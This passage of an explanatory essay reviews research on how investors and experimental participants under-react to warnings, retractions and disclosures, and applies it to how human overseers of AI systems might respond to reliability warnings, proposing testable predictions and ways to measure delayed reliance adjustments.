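The researchers therefore tested whose forecasts investors had relied on, using the companies with at least four accurate analysts. They measured each earnings surprise against the consensus, the accurate half's average and the other half's average, and estimated how strongly the share price responded to each version. If investors had relied on the accurate analysts, the price should have responded most to the surprise measured against those analysts' forecasts. The response was strongest for the consensus, with a coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the accurate analysts and 0.60 for the others. The difference between 0.69 and 0.60 is statistically significant, so investors did give the accurate analysts some extra weight.

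Neglecting the analysts' records cost investors little on the day of the announcement. A trader who bought shares when the accurate analysts were more optimistic than the rest, and sold them when they were less optimistic, would have earned between 0.14% and 0.24% over two days, before costs. The stronger response to the consensus was also no longer statistically significant when Michaely and colleagues counted only the best 30% of analysts as accurate, or when they judged accuracy over most of a year instead of by the last forecast.

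They found firmer evidence in analysts' advice to buy or sell. In the month after an earnings announcement, shares that the accurate analysts had upgraded beat those they had downgraded by 0.85 percentage points. For the less accurate analysts, the difference was 0.14 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups appeared under every definition of accuracy the researchers tried. Investors had responded more strongly to the accurate analysts' advice when it came out, but apparently not strongly enough.

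Some of the paper's results may reflect risk rather than neglect. Michaely and colleagues found that price drift after earnings news occurred mainly when the accurate analysts disagreed more than analysts in general did. When this kind of disagreement was common across the market, a standard index of expected market volatility tended to rise the following month. The researchers infer that the disagreement reflects a market-wide risk, and that this "points in the direction of a rational explanation" for drift. This does not explain why investors followed the consensus, but it is a reason not to treat every predictable return in the paper as a mistake.

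### Errors that a formula can predict

Analysts can also err in the same direction, because they share reasons to be too optimistic. Their employers may want investment banking business from the companies the analysts cover, and the analysts themselves want access to those companies' managers. An investor who knew where the optimism was greatest could correct for it. In *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (2012), the accounting researcher Eric So looked for evidence that investors don't make this correction.

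He predicted each company's earnings for the next year with a formula that uses only published facts, such as its current earnings, dividends, growth in assets and share price. He fitted the formula to past data, applied it to the company's latest accounts, and subtracted the analysts' consensus forecast from the result. A negative number suggests that the analysts are too optimistic, and a positive one that they are too pessimistic. The sample has 51,591 annual observations of companies from 1980 to 2009.

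Analysts' forecasts were better than the formula's overall, with a correlation of 0.78 with actual earnings, compared with 0.73 for the formula. But analysts overestimated earnings by an average of 22 cents a share. When the formula gave a lower figure than the analysts' consensus, earnings tended to fall short of the consensus, and analysts tended to cut their forecasts before the announcement. The best forecast combined the two, with more weight on the analysts.

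Share prices did not fully reflect this. The fifth of companies for which the formula was most optimistic relative to the analysts returned 5.8 percentage points more over the next year than the fifth for which it was least optimistic. The difference was positive in 22 of the 30 years and larger among small companies. It was still about 5% a year after adjusting for standard measures of risk. Some of it arose at the next earnings announcement, when the three-day gap was about five times what it would have been if the difference had built up evenly over the year. This suggests the announcement corrected a mistaken expectation.

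Hughes, Liu and Su had reached the opposite conclusion in 2008, inferring that investors already allowed for analysts' errors. They too could predict the errors, but they could not earn abnormal returns from the predictions. The studies disagree because they used different statistical methods. Hughes and colleagues predicted each year's errors from the relationship between past errors and published facts about companies. According to So, analysts' errors also depend on things a researcher can't observe, such as pressure from an employer. If that pressure is greater for fast-growing companies, the method will mix up the effect of pressure with the effect of growth, and its predictions may be too high for some companies and too low for others. Forecasting earnings directly, as So did, avoids much of this problem.

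His argument is persuasive, and in his data his method predicted both errors and returns better than the older one. But it also weakens the case that investors disregarded a visible warning. If specialists could study the same kind of data and miss the pattern because they chose the wrong regression, an ordinary investor could hardly have seen it. It was easier to know that analysts lean towards optimism. Research he cites suggests that large investors acted on this, since they tended to profit by trading against analysts' recommendations, while small investors lost money by following them. An average price response would not show that difference.

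### Profit that rests on estimates

A company's profit includes money it hasn't yet received. Suppose a manufacturer ships $3 million of goods in December on credit. It counts the sale in this year's profit, but if some customers never pay, it will take a loss later. Accountants call the estimated, non-cash part of profit accruals. Unsold stock also creates accruals, because its book value is an estimate too. A company with high profit and little cash coming in has therefore given investors a reason to doubt that the profit will last.

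*Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows* (Sloan, 1996) tested whether investors use this warning, with 40,679 annual observations of US companies from 1962 to 1991. Sloan calculated accruals as the rise in short-term assets other than cash, minus the rise in most short-term liabilities, minus depreciation, and counted the rest of the profit as cash.

Sloan first estimated how persistent each part of profit was. A persistence of 0.8 means that an extra dollar of profit this year goes with an extra 80 cents next year, for a company of a given size. He then estimated the persistence that investors had assumed. Share prices should respond only to profit that investors did not expect, so he could infer their expectations from the price response. He did this with the actual figures and again after ranking companies from 1 to 10 on each measure, which stops a few extreme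 companies from dominating the result.

| Part of profit | Actual persistence | Persistence that investors assumed | Actual, using ranks | Assumed, using ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | 0.765 | 0.911 | 0.565 | 0.675 |
| Cash | 0.855 | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.747 |

In Sloan's test using the actual figures, investors treated the less reliable part of profit as the more lasting one, so the attention weight *m* was below zero. In the test using ranks, they had the order right but underestimated the difference. The true gap in persistence was 0.273 and investors assumed a gap of 0.072, about a quarter of that, so *m* was around 0.26. Sloan accepts that the size of the mistake depends on how one sets up the test.

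Investors knew how reliable profit usually is. When Sloan did not separate profit into its two parts, actual persistence was 0.841 and investors had assumed 0.840. But they did not adjust enough for companies whose profit was less reliable than usual. The attention formula describes this kind of mistake.

The mistake was large enough to affect returns. In the year after their accounts became available, shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest accruals beat shares of similar-sized companies by 4.9%, and those in the tenth with the highest accruals trailed them by 5.5%. The difference of 10.4 percentage points was positive in 28 of the 30 years, which makes it hard to explain as a reward for risk. The difference shrank to 4.8 points in the second year.

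More than 40% of the difference arose in the few days around the next four earnings announcements, which made up less than 5% of trading days. Nearly all of this came from companies with low accruals, whose profits turned out better than investors expected. High accruals were the warning sign, and the fall for those companies happened between announcements. Of these companies, 34.5% delayed at least one announcement, compared with 28.5% of those with low accruals. Sloan suggests that investors learned of bad news before the companies announced it, and the delays themselves may have been one sign of it.

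Until 1988, companies didn't have to publish a statement of cash flows, so for most of the period investors had to work out accruals from the balance sheet. Sloan points out that gathering and processing this information for thousands of companies was costly. He allows that the 10.4 points might be "a normal return to an active investment strategy", meaning compensation for doing the analysis.

### Has the neglect of accruals faded?

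Dey and Lim (2015), in *Accrual reliability, earnings persistence, and stock prices*, repeated a 2005 study by Richardson and colleagues with more recent US data. The original study sorted accruals into categories and rated how reliable each one was. It found that profit was less persistent when it depended on the less reliable categories, and that investors did not fully anticipate this. Dey and Lim confirmed the finding on persistence. This shows that accruals contain a warning, but not whether investors notice it.

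Green, Hand and Soliman report in *Going, Going, Gone?* that the returns Sloan found have shrunk in US markets until they are, on average, no longer reliably positive. They attribute part of the decline to hedge funds that bought shares in companies with low accruals and sold shares in those with high accruals. If they are right, the returns could have shrunk without most investors paying more attention to accruals, as with the decline in price drift.

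The warning may also have become less necessary. After several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company reporting. O'Donovan (2021), in *Understanding the Asset Growth Anomaly*, studied a related pattern, in which companies whose assets grow quickly later earn low returns. Part of that growth came from managers adjusting the accounts to improve reported profit, and this part used to predict low returns but no longer does. O'Donovan presents evidence that the Act reduced the mispricing from these adjustments. If managers now manipulate accounts less, investors who trust reported profit make smaller mistakes even if they are no more careful than before.

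### Ignored, used in part, or too laborious to compute?

None of these studies shows investors completely ignoring a warning. Sloan's estimates from the actual figures come closest, with investors giving accruals too much credit, but the same test on ranked figures shows that investors partly used the warning. The table lists what investors would have had to do alongside what the evidence supports.

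| Sign | Work needed to use it | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of late accounts | Reading a short form | Used in part |
| Managers' promise to file soon | Comparing it with other facts about the company | Discounted about as much as it deserved |
| An analyst's past errors | Ranking the analysts of each company every year | Used in part, at little cost to investors |
| Errors common to a company's analysts | Fitting a formula to data on thousands of companies | Laborious to compute |
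| High accruals | Calculating them from the balance sheet, until 1988 | Used in part at best, but laborious to compute |

A plain notice does not seem to be enough by itself to produce a full response from investors, which suggests that effort is not the only obstacle. Only about a fifth of the price response to late accounts came at once, and by the ranked estimate investors allowed for about a quarter of the difference between accruals and cash. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which sign drew the fuller response, but both are low. An investor can read in a minute that a company's accounts will be late, but still has to decide how much less the company is worth, which is harder and which the form doesn't help with.

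An overseer who reads that an AI model "may be less reliable on legal questions" faces the same difficulty. A published error rate would reduce it, but the overseer would still have to use that rate to estimate the risk in the case at hand. An overseer who could discover the problem only by analysing months of logs is more like an investor before 1988, and failing to do that analysis is weak evidence of inattention.

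Prices can't show whether an investor never opened the late-filing notice or read it and adjusted too little. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can rule out the first explanation by making sure that participants have read the warning.

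## Do people still under-react when the warning cannot be missed?

People still under-react to at least one kind of warning they cannot miss, a notice that earlier evidence was uninformative. In an experiment reported in *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) told participants that an earlier piece of evidence had carried no information. Participants then changed their beliefs only about half as much as they did after equally informative new evidence, although the notice was on the screen and the rules of the task fixed its correct weight. Simple inattention explains this poorly, and the researchers attribute it to the difficulty of working out what such a notice implies. In other experiments, people respond too little to strong evidence but too much to weak evidence, so an overseer might give a weak warning too much weight.

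### Taking back a piece of evidence

In each round of the experiment, a computer put five balls in a virtual box. One was the "truth ball", which was equally likely to be yellow or blue. The other four were "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants had to judge the colour of the truth ball. They saw the colour of a ball drawn at random, but not whether it was the truth ball. The ball then went back into the box.

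After two draws, participants saw either another draw or a check on an earlier one. For a check, the computer picked an earlier draw at random and revealed whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. Revealing a noise ball counts as a retraction, because its colour gives no information about the truth ball. After each step, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each colour was, and accurate answers raised their chance of earning an extra $6. Earlier draws stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

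Bayes' rule gives the correct answers. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. A yellow draw is therefore 1.5 times as likely when the truth ball is yellow, which moves even odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. A blue draw has the opposite effect. Suppose that the first draw is yellow and the second is blue, which brings the odds back to even. Now compare a third draw that is yellow with a retraction of the blue draw:

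odds after a new yellow draw = 3/2 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 3/2

odds after the blue draw is retracted = 3/2

Taking back a blue draw should move a person's belief exactly as far as showing them a new yellow one, because the chance that the truth ball is yellow is 60% in both cases.

In the main version, 366 participants each played 32 rounds. Gonçalves and colleagues found that a new draw moved beliefs by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and an equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points less, a shortfall of 50%. The shortfall was about 55% when they measured beliefs in log-odds, a scale on which a piece of evidence should have the same effect whatever the person believed before. If we take the response to a new draw as full attention, the attention weight *m* for a retraction was about a half.

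General weakness at probability can't explain the gap. The correct answer in the example is 60% in both cases, so a person who answers 55% because they are too timid with all evidence, or because they cling to what they already believe, should do so both times. Distrust of the computer is also an unlikely explanation. When a check revealed the truth ball, participants' average confidence in their answers rose from about 60 to about 90 out of 100, so most of them evidently believed the checks.

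The size of the shortfall depended on what participants already believed. The table gives the weight they placed on each kind of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight.

| Evidence | Against current belief | In support of current belief |
|---|---|---|
| New draw | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| Retraction | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Participants overweighted new draws that agreed with their current belief, but they did not overweight retractions that did. When the news went against their belief, the gap between retractions and new draws was smaller, but participants still gave retractions well under half their proper weight. An overseer who trusts an AI system and then learns that some of the evidence for trusting it was worthless is also receiving news against a current belief.

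### Inattention or complexity?

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that people use retractions badly because retractions are more complex than other evidence. The colour of a draw is direct evidence about the colour of the truth ball. To use the news that the second draw was noise, a person has to combine it with the fact that the draw was blue, and then work out what they would have believed without that draw.

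Three measurements fit this account. Participants took 6% to 10% longer to respond to a retraction, depending on the comparison. A typical answer took about nine seconds, so the extra time was less than a second, but someone who was skipping the notices should have answered faster. Participants' answers were also 1.1 points further from the correct ones than after an equivalent new draw, and they varied more when the same person faced the same evidence again.

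The researchers sketch a model in which a person gets a blurred impression of how strong a piece of evidence is and sharpens it by thinking for longer. The weight they give to the evidence is

weight = *V* / (*V* + *N* / *T*),

where *V* is how much the strength of evidence varies, *N* is the blur in a single impression, and *T* is the time spent. More time should raise the weight. Participants spent more time on retractions and still gave them less weight, so in this model the blur must have been greater.

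Retractions of the latest draw should be easier to use, because a person can return to their previous belief, whereas retracting an older draw leaves a set of evidence they have never considered. Participants answered faster when the retraction concerned the latest draw, and the shortfall was 35% to 40%, compared with 50% to 55% overall. They also responded less to a new draw if it followed a retraction.

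Carelessness does not explain the result. Everyone had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting, and about 60% got them all right at the first attempt, compared with the 0.2% expected from random guessing. When the researchers kept only these participants, or dropped those who often moved the slider the wrong way, the shortfall stayed the same or grew slightly. People who answer at random make the shortfall look smaller, because they treat retractions and new draws alike. The shortfall was also similar among participants who did better on a maths test, and in the second half of the experiment, when participants had more practice.

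In another version, 164 participants read with every retraction that a noise ball is uninformative and that "you should ignore that you have seen it". Their answers were not significantly better, so confusion about the notice's purpose is unlikely to be the whole problem.

The complexity account does not easily explain this result either, because the instruction should have made the task easier. A shorter version, in which participants saw one draw and then either a retraction or a second draw, should also have been easier. After a retraction, the correct answer was the 50% they had started from, yet the shortfall was about as large as in the main version. Gonçalves and colleagues caution against comparing the two versions directly, since the effect varies with the evidence that came before. They also point to puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem, about a prize behind one of three doors,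 in which people often persist in a mistake after someone explains the correct reasoning. But if even the shorter version is too complex, the amount of arithmetic can't be the main problem.

The evidence is therefore stronger against plain inattention than for complexity as the explanation. The two explanations overlap, since limited attention includes seeing a fact but using only part of it. But an overseer who read a notice and couldn't work out what it implied would need help with the inference, and making the notice more conspicuous would not provide that. Participants may not have known they needed help. Their confidence fell by only about 2 points out of 100 after a retraction, although their answers had become clearly worse.

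### Corrections to false stories

Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the continued influence effect, in how people read stories. In a typical experiment, participants read a report of a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says that there were none. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read about it. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, this happens even when people remember the correction, and even when researchers have warned them in advance that misinformation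 persists.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small (r = -0.05) and only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and fit the audience's worldview.

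Researchers disagree about how to average such studies. Chan and Albarracín concluded from 75 studies that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this result came from pooling two types of effect into one estimate. Chan and Albarracín (2025) reply that they combined several lines of research on correction to judge how well debunking works as a whole.

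A more basic objection is that people may be right to keep some of their original belief. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, point out that a correction deserves full weight only under certain assumptions. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* identifies two that earlier research had overlooked, about how reliable the sources are and whether they depend on each other. If a firefighter reports flammable liquids and the warehouse owner later denies it, a sensible reader might still suspect the liquids were there. Desai and colleagues found that many participants accepted assumptions that would make it rational to keep some of the original belief, although very few could do the full Bayesian calculation.

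The weight a retraction deserves also depends on how it was selected, as Gonçalves and colleagues note. In their experiment, the chance that the truth ball is yellow is 69% after two yellow draws. If a random check shows that the first draw was noise, the chance falls to 60%. Suppose instead that the computer searches the draws for a noise ball and announces one whenever it finds one. If it announces the first draw, the second is more likely to be genuine, because the computer could have announced that one instead. The chance then falls only to 67%. A researcher who expected 60% would mistake the correct answer of 67% for under-reaction. A software company that searches its records for faulty outputs and announces them is closer to this deliberate search than to a random check.

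The story experiments therefore can't show how much of the continued influence is a mistake, but the ball experiment can, because the computer chose its checks at random and participants had no reason to doubt them.

### Strong warnings and weak ones

People can give evidence too much weight as well as too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports an experiment in which a computer picked one of two decks and 500 participants saw one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, by a margin that changed from round to round. The more the decks differed, the stronger the card was as evidence of which deck the computer had picked. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong as it was.

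The strength of a piece of evidence here is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. On that scale, the average responses fit a simple formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76.

The next table uses the formula to work out typical answers for a person who starts at 50%.

| Correct answer after seeing the card | Answer implied by the formula | Weight on the evidence |
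|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The error with weak evidence is large in proportion but small in percentage points. At the other end of the table, a person who should put the chance of being wrong at 5% puts it at 12%.

The researchers propose that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely. This fits the finding that the pattern was stronger in participants who were less consistent, had less practice or did worse on a short reasoning test. But when the two decks were identical, so that the card carried no information, 96% of participants ignored it and answered exactly 50%. People may also treat a familiar AI disclaimer as uninformative.

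The pattern also appeared outside card games. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after several events in a game. Fans over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and under-reacted to baskets late in the fourth, which are strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and in options on US shares moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak, and too little or about the right amount when the outcome was near. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that price drift fits the same account, because an earnings surprise is strong news about a company's near future, but they don't test this directly.

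An overseer who followed the card formula and inspected any output with more than a 10% risk of a fault could over-react to a weak warning and under-react to a strong one. A weak flag that multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.1 should raise the risk from 9% to 9.8%, but the overseer would estimate 10.3% and inspect the output unnecessarily. A strong alarm that multiplies the odds by 20 should raise the risk from 1% to 16.8%, but the overseer would estimate 7.1% and let the output through. These figures are only illustrative, because the lowest starting probability in the card experiments was 25% and the participants weren't looking for faults.

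People also misjudge how much evidence to gather. In an earlier version of the research, participants could pay to see up to three cards before answering. They bought too many when the cards were weak evidence and too few when the cards were strong evidence. They also responded less to several cards than to a single card as strong as all of them combined. If overseers behave like this, a series of modest warnings could move them less than a single warning of the same combined strength.

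The strength of the evidence does not explain the shortfall in the ball experiment. A draw there should move a person from 50% to 60%, just below the 64% at which over-response turned into under-response in the card experiment. As expected, participants responded slightly too strongly to new draws. A retraction of the same strength should have produced a similar response, but it produced about half as much. The theory assumes that people know which way to move, and participants may have been unsure, because it takes some thought to see that removing a blue draw is evidence for yellow. An extension of the theory predicts under-response when people are unsure of the direction.

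People also don't under-react to every retraction. A study by Bhuller and Sigstad found that people over-reacted when the retracted information was of a kind that Augenblick and colleagues, who cite the study, consider weak. So the shortfall of about a half is well measured for one kind of notice, but it would be wrong to apply it to warnings in general.

### When people notice only part of a warning

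The strength of most warnings depends on several features, such as how bad a reading is and how often the instrument is right. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people over-react or under-react depending on which features they neglect. If they neglect only one, they tend to over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, as in the card experiment. If they neglect several, they may over-react to both.

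In experiments by Bastianello and Imas, participants saw a company's monthly profits and judged whether the company was good or bad. Profits depended partly on luck, and the experimenters varied how long luck lasted. High profits were good evidence of a good company when luck faded quickly, but when it lingered they could be left over from an earlier lucky month. In the results the researchers presented in 2025, participants gave about half weight to the size of the surprise in profits and no weight to how long luck lasted, behaving as if it always lasted a moderate time.

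The table uses a simplified version of their formula to show the effect of this neglect. It describes a person who starts from even odds and judges the surprise correctly but always assumes that 60% of one month's luck carries over to the next. The surprise is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for random variation.

| Luck that carries over | Surprise in profits | Correct chance that the company is good | Chance according to this person |
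|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 64% | 54% |
| 10% | 2 | 90% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 51% | 54% |
| 90% | 2 | 55% | 71% |

This person gives the same two answers whether a company's luck fades or lingers, so they under-react to both surprises when it fades and over-react to both when it lingers. They over-react most to the large surprise when luck lingers, because they notice the striking figure and ignore the reason to discount it. Someone who watches an AI system could make the same error when an unreliable monitor raises an alarm about a severe fault.

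Bastianello and Imas then tried to correct the neglect. They asked some participants extra questions about how long luck lasts and had them describe examples from their own lives. These participants gave more weight to how long luck lasts, but they became less sensitive to the size of the surprise. If attention works the same way in oversight, a display that emphasizes an alarm's reliability may make people respond less to how serious the fault is.

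## What would the same pattern look like among people who oversee AI?

If overseers treat warnings as investors and experimental participants did, they will adjust too little at first, especially in some conditions. The earlier evidence suggests five predictions, each of which an experiment or a company's records could refute. The comparison with markets may not hold, mainly because overseers have less to gain than investors from correcting a mistake and fewer chances to discover one.

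### Five predictions

If the same pattern holds, overseers will at first adjust less than a strong, credible warning justifies. The prediction fails if they adjust fully at once, or if they don't adjust at all, which would mean they had missed or dismissed the warning. It covers only strong warnings, because people in the card experiments over-reacted to weak evidence. Testing it also requires knowing how much overseers should adjust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 for an AI tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Bids fell as errors increased, but we can't tell whether the six-cent drop was too small without knowing how much the errors reduced the tool's value.

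The response to a warning should be smaller when other tasks compete for attention, as Hirshleifer and colleagues found on days crowded with earnings reports. A company could test this by sending the same warning to overseers randomly assigned long or short queues. If crowding only delays the response, as it seems to in share prices, the busy group should catch up later. A slower response isn't always a mistake, though. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on stock analysts who are slower to cover one of two companies that report on the same day. Analysts who prioritize the shares their big clients value most are more likely to make a list of star analysts the next year. Busy overseers who postpone minor warnings may be making a similar choice, so the test needs a warning serious enough to come first.

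If the same pattern holds, overseers who consult several sources of unequal quality will give the weaker ones too much weight, as investors did with analysts' forecasts. Suppose that one item in five is faulty, and two AI checkers disagree about an item. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. If the better checker passes the item and the weaker one flags it, the risk of a fault is 4%. If they swap verdicts, the risk is 60%. An overseer who treats the checkers as equally reliable will estimate 20% both times. Investors gave the better analysts some extra weight, so overseers' estimates should fall between 20% and the correct figures. The prediction fails if their estimates are close to 4% and 60%.

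A warning that gives a specific reason should produce a fuller response, as it did when companies blamed late accounts on accounting problems. But investors' first response was least complete when companies cited events such as staff turnover, so the reason probably has to help people judge how serious the problem is. An overseer might be able to judge that from "less accurate on contracts under foreign law" but not from "less accurate". The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes an experiment that compared people who received descriptions of an AI's failure patterns with people who didn't, and measured how many errors they detected. That design can show whether descriptions help, but the people who get them also have more information, so a researcher looking for under-weighting would have to compare each group's response with what its own warning justified.

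If the same pattern holds, overseers will make least use of signs they have to work out for themselves, as investors had to with accruals. *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* provides a cleaner comparison, between companies and their suppliers from 1981 to 2004. When the share prices of a supplier's main customers moved sharply, 94% of the customers' seven-month price response came in the first month, compared with 60% of the supplier's, because investors were slow to work out what the customers' news meant for the supplier's sales. An overseer would face a similar task if they supervised a document checker and read that the language model it runs on had become less accurate, in a notice that didn't mention the checker. The prediction would be wrong if overseers who receive raw logs respond as strongly as those who receive the failure rate calculated from them.

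### Where overseers differ from a market

DellaVigna and Pollet name three forces that might remove the effects of inattention from share prices: incentives, the pooling of many investors' information, and traders who profit by correcting mistakes. All three are usually weaker among overseers. A trader who sees that others have underestimated bad news can bet against the share, which pushes the price towards the right level, but a reviewer who catches a fault may gain nothing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that productivity targets can even reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

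Adding overseers doesn't necessarily reproduce the pooling. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework for oversight to a case of AI-assisted hiring and found that two official overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible. The closest counterpart to the trader who corrects a price is someone in charge of the whole system, such as a senior doctor who can suspend a diagnostic tool throughout a hospital. If that person heeds a warning, they can make up for many reviewers who fail to.

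Overseers also often learn late, or never, whether they were right. An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. The assistant consistently argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

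| Did participants learn the correct answer after each conversation? | Followed the reliable assistant | Followed the unreliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the two assistants were about equally persuasive. People could not tell from the conversation alone which one deserved their trust, so an overseer comparing several AI systems would need their accuracy records. The result also casts doubt on whether overseers' reliance would drift as share prices do. A share price finishes adjusting partly because later facts, such as the next quarter's earnings, expose the original error. If nobody tells an overseer which outputs were wrong, the overseer's reliance may never fully adjust.

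Motivation may be a problem too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that overseers can feel useless when a highly accurate system leaves them little to contribute. Overseers who feel this way may no longer expect to be needed when a warning appears that the system has got worse.

This suggests that overseers will do worse than markets, but an employer has remedies that a market lacks. It can train overseers, or set rules in advance for how they must respond to a given warning, so that they don't have to decide how much weight to give it. It can also hand the decision to software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automatic check that replaces the user's approval of actions proposed by the company's programming agent. Willison, a software developer, reports that only 13.6% of the 1,053 people in Anthropic's test refused a clearly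 dangerous command, whereas the check would have blocked 89% of such commands. The decision returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so people still decide in the sessions where the check has blocked the most actions.

### When a dashboard shows no warning

A dashboard without a warning may mean that the system is working well, or that someone chose not to show a problem. Economists have studied such disclosure choices, and their classic argument is that hiding bad news doesn't work. The seller of the best product reveals its quality, so buyers assume that every silent seller has something worse. The next-best seller then reveals its quality to escape that assumption, and so on down to the worst.

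Real buyers seem less suspicious. Until US rules made fat labelling compulsory in 1994, mainly low-fat salad dressings displayed their fat content. Once every brand had to display it, the fattier dressings lost market share, so some shoppers had evidently not guessed why the figure was missing.

Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, explain this with two lapses. Some of the audience miss what an informed party discloses, and some don't become suspicious when it discloses nothing. In either case they keep their original belief, which is the average for all cases. The informed party can't lie, but it can choose between disclosure and silence, and it picks the one that leaves the better average impression. If more people notice a disclosure than notice a silence, it will hide results below a certain level.

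We can apply this to an AI vendor whose dashboard has a panel for each type of task. The vendor may leave out any panel it likes. Suppose that accuracy ranges evenly from 50% to 100% across task types, so an overseer who knows nothing about a particular type expects 75%. If *d* is the share of overseers who take in a figure on display, and *s* is the share who think about why one is missing, the model gives

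share of panels left out = (*d* − *s*) / (2*d* − *s*).

When *d* is 80% and *s* is 40%, the vendor leaves out the worst third of the panels, which all have accuracy below 67% and average 58%. The suspicious 40% of overseers work out this average, while the other 60% still assume 75%.

If *s* rose to 60%, the vendor would leave out only a fifth of the panels. But it would leave out more if more overseers read the published figures, because a poor figure does the vendor more damage when more people read it. If all overseers read the figures and still only 40% thought about gaps, the vendor would leave out 37.5% of the panels.

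A display about one subject can also draw attention away from another. Hirshleifer and colleagues extend the model to two subjects and assume that a person can attend to only one. Under that assumption, a conspicuous figure on coding errors makes overseers less likely to ask why there is none for legal errors, and a rule that forces vendors to publish more about coding leads them to disclose less about law. If the displays are eye-catching enough, requiring disclosure on both subjects can make people's beliefs less accurate overall. These results depend on a strong assumption, since a figure for one task might instead remind an overseer to ask about the others.

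There is some laboratory evidence for the basic idea. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player decided whether to reveal information to another. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

The lack of a warning means something different when nobody is choosing what to show. Suppose an organisation runs its own alarm, which catches 70% of performance declines and never goes off falsely, and there is a 10% chance of a decline in any month. After a month without an alarm, the risk that the system has declined is 3.2%. An overseer who ignores the lack of an alarm will still estimate 10% and be too cautious, which is the reverse of the vendor case. One who treats it as proof that nothing is wrong will estimate zero. If the monitor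 has stopped receiving data, the dashboard may look the same, but the correct estimate is still 10%.

### Measuring a late response

Finance researchers measure slow adjustment by how much of the total price response comes late. The same idea works for reliance, but it takes two ratios:

immediate share = change at once / eventual change

completeness = eventual change / change that the warning justified

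A hypothetical team accepts 80% of an AI system's outputs without checking them. It then gets a warning that justifies accepting only 30% unchecked, because the other 70% are now risky enough to be worth inspecting. The team cuts its rate to 60% at once and to 40% after a month. The immediate share is 50%, because 20 points of the eventual 40-point change came at once. Completeness is 80%, because the team made 40 of the 50 points of change that the warning justified. Multiplying the two ratios gives 40%, the share of the justified change that came at once, which is the closest equivalent to the attention weight *m*.

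Studies of prices can use the immediate share alone if the price eventually reaches the right level, but a team may never get there. The table shows how four teams, all starting from 80%, could respond to the same warning.

| Team | Rate at once | Rate after a month | Immediate share | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts slowly and stops short | 60% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Adjusts slightly and stops | 70% | 70% | 100% | 20% |
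| Over-reacts, then settles | 20% | 30% | 120% | 100% |
| Adjusts fully at once | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

By the immediate share alone, the team that adjusts slightly looks as good as the one that adjusts fully.

The missing fifth can also do more harm than the delay. If the team in the example handles 1,000 outputs a week and its rate falls steadily over four weeks, it will accept about 800 outputs during those weeks that it should have checked. It will then accept another 100 a week for as long as its rate stays at 40%, so after eight more weeks the permanent shortfall will have done as much harm as the first four weeks did.

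Reliance can fall for reasons unrelated to a warning, just as share prices move with the market, so the measure needs a comparison group. If reliance fell from 80% to 75% over the same month in similar teams that received no warning, the warning accounts for only 35 of the 40 points. The immediate share is then 57%, assuming the other teams' change came after the first day. A team may also rely on the system less later because it has seen the system fail, which would be a response to new evidence rather than a late response to the warning.

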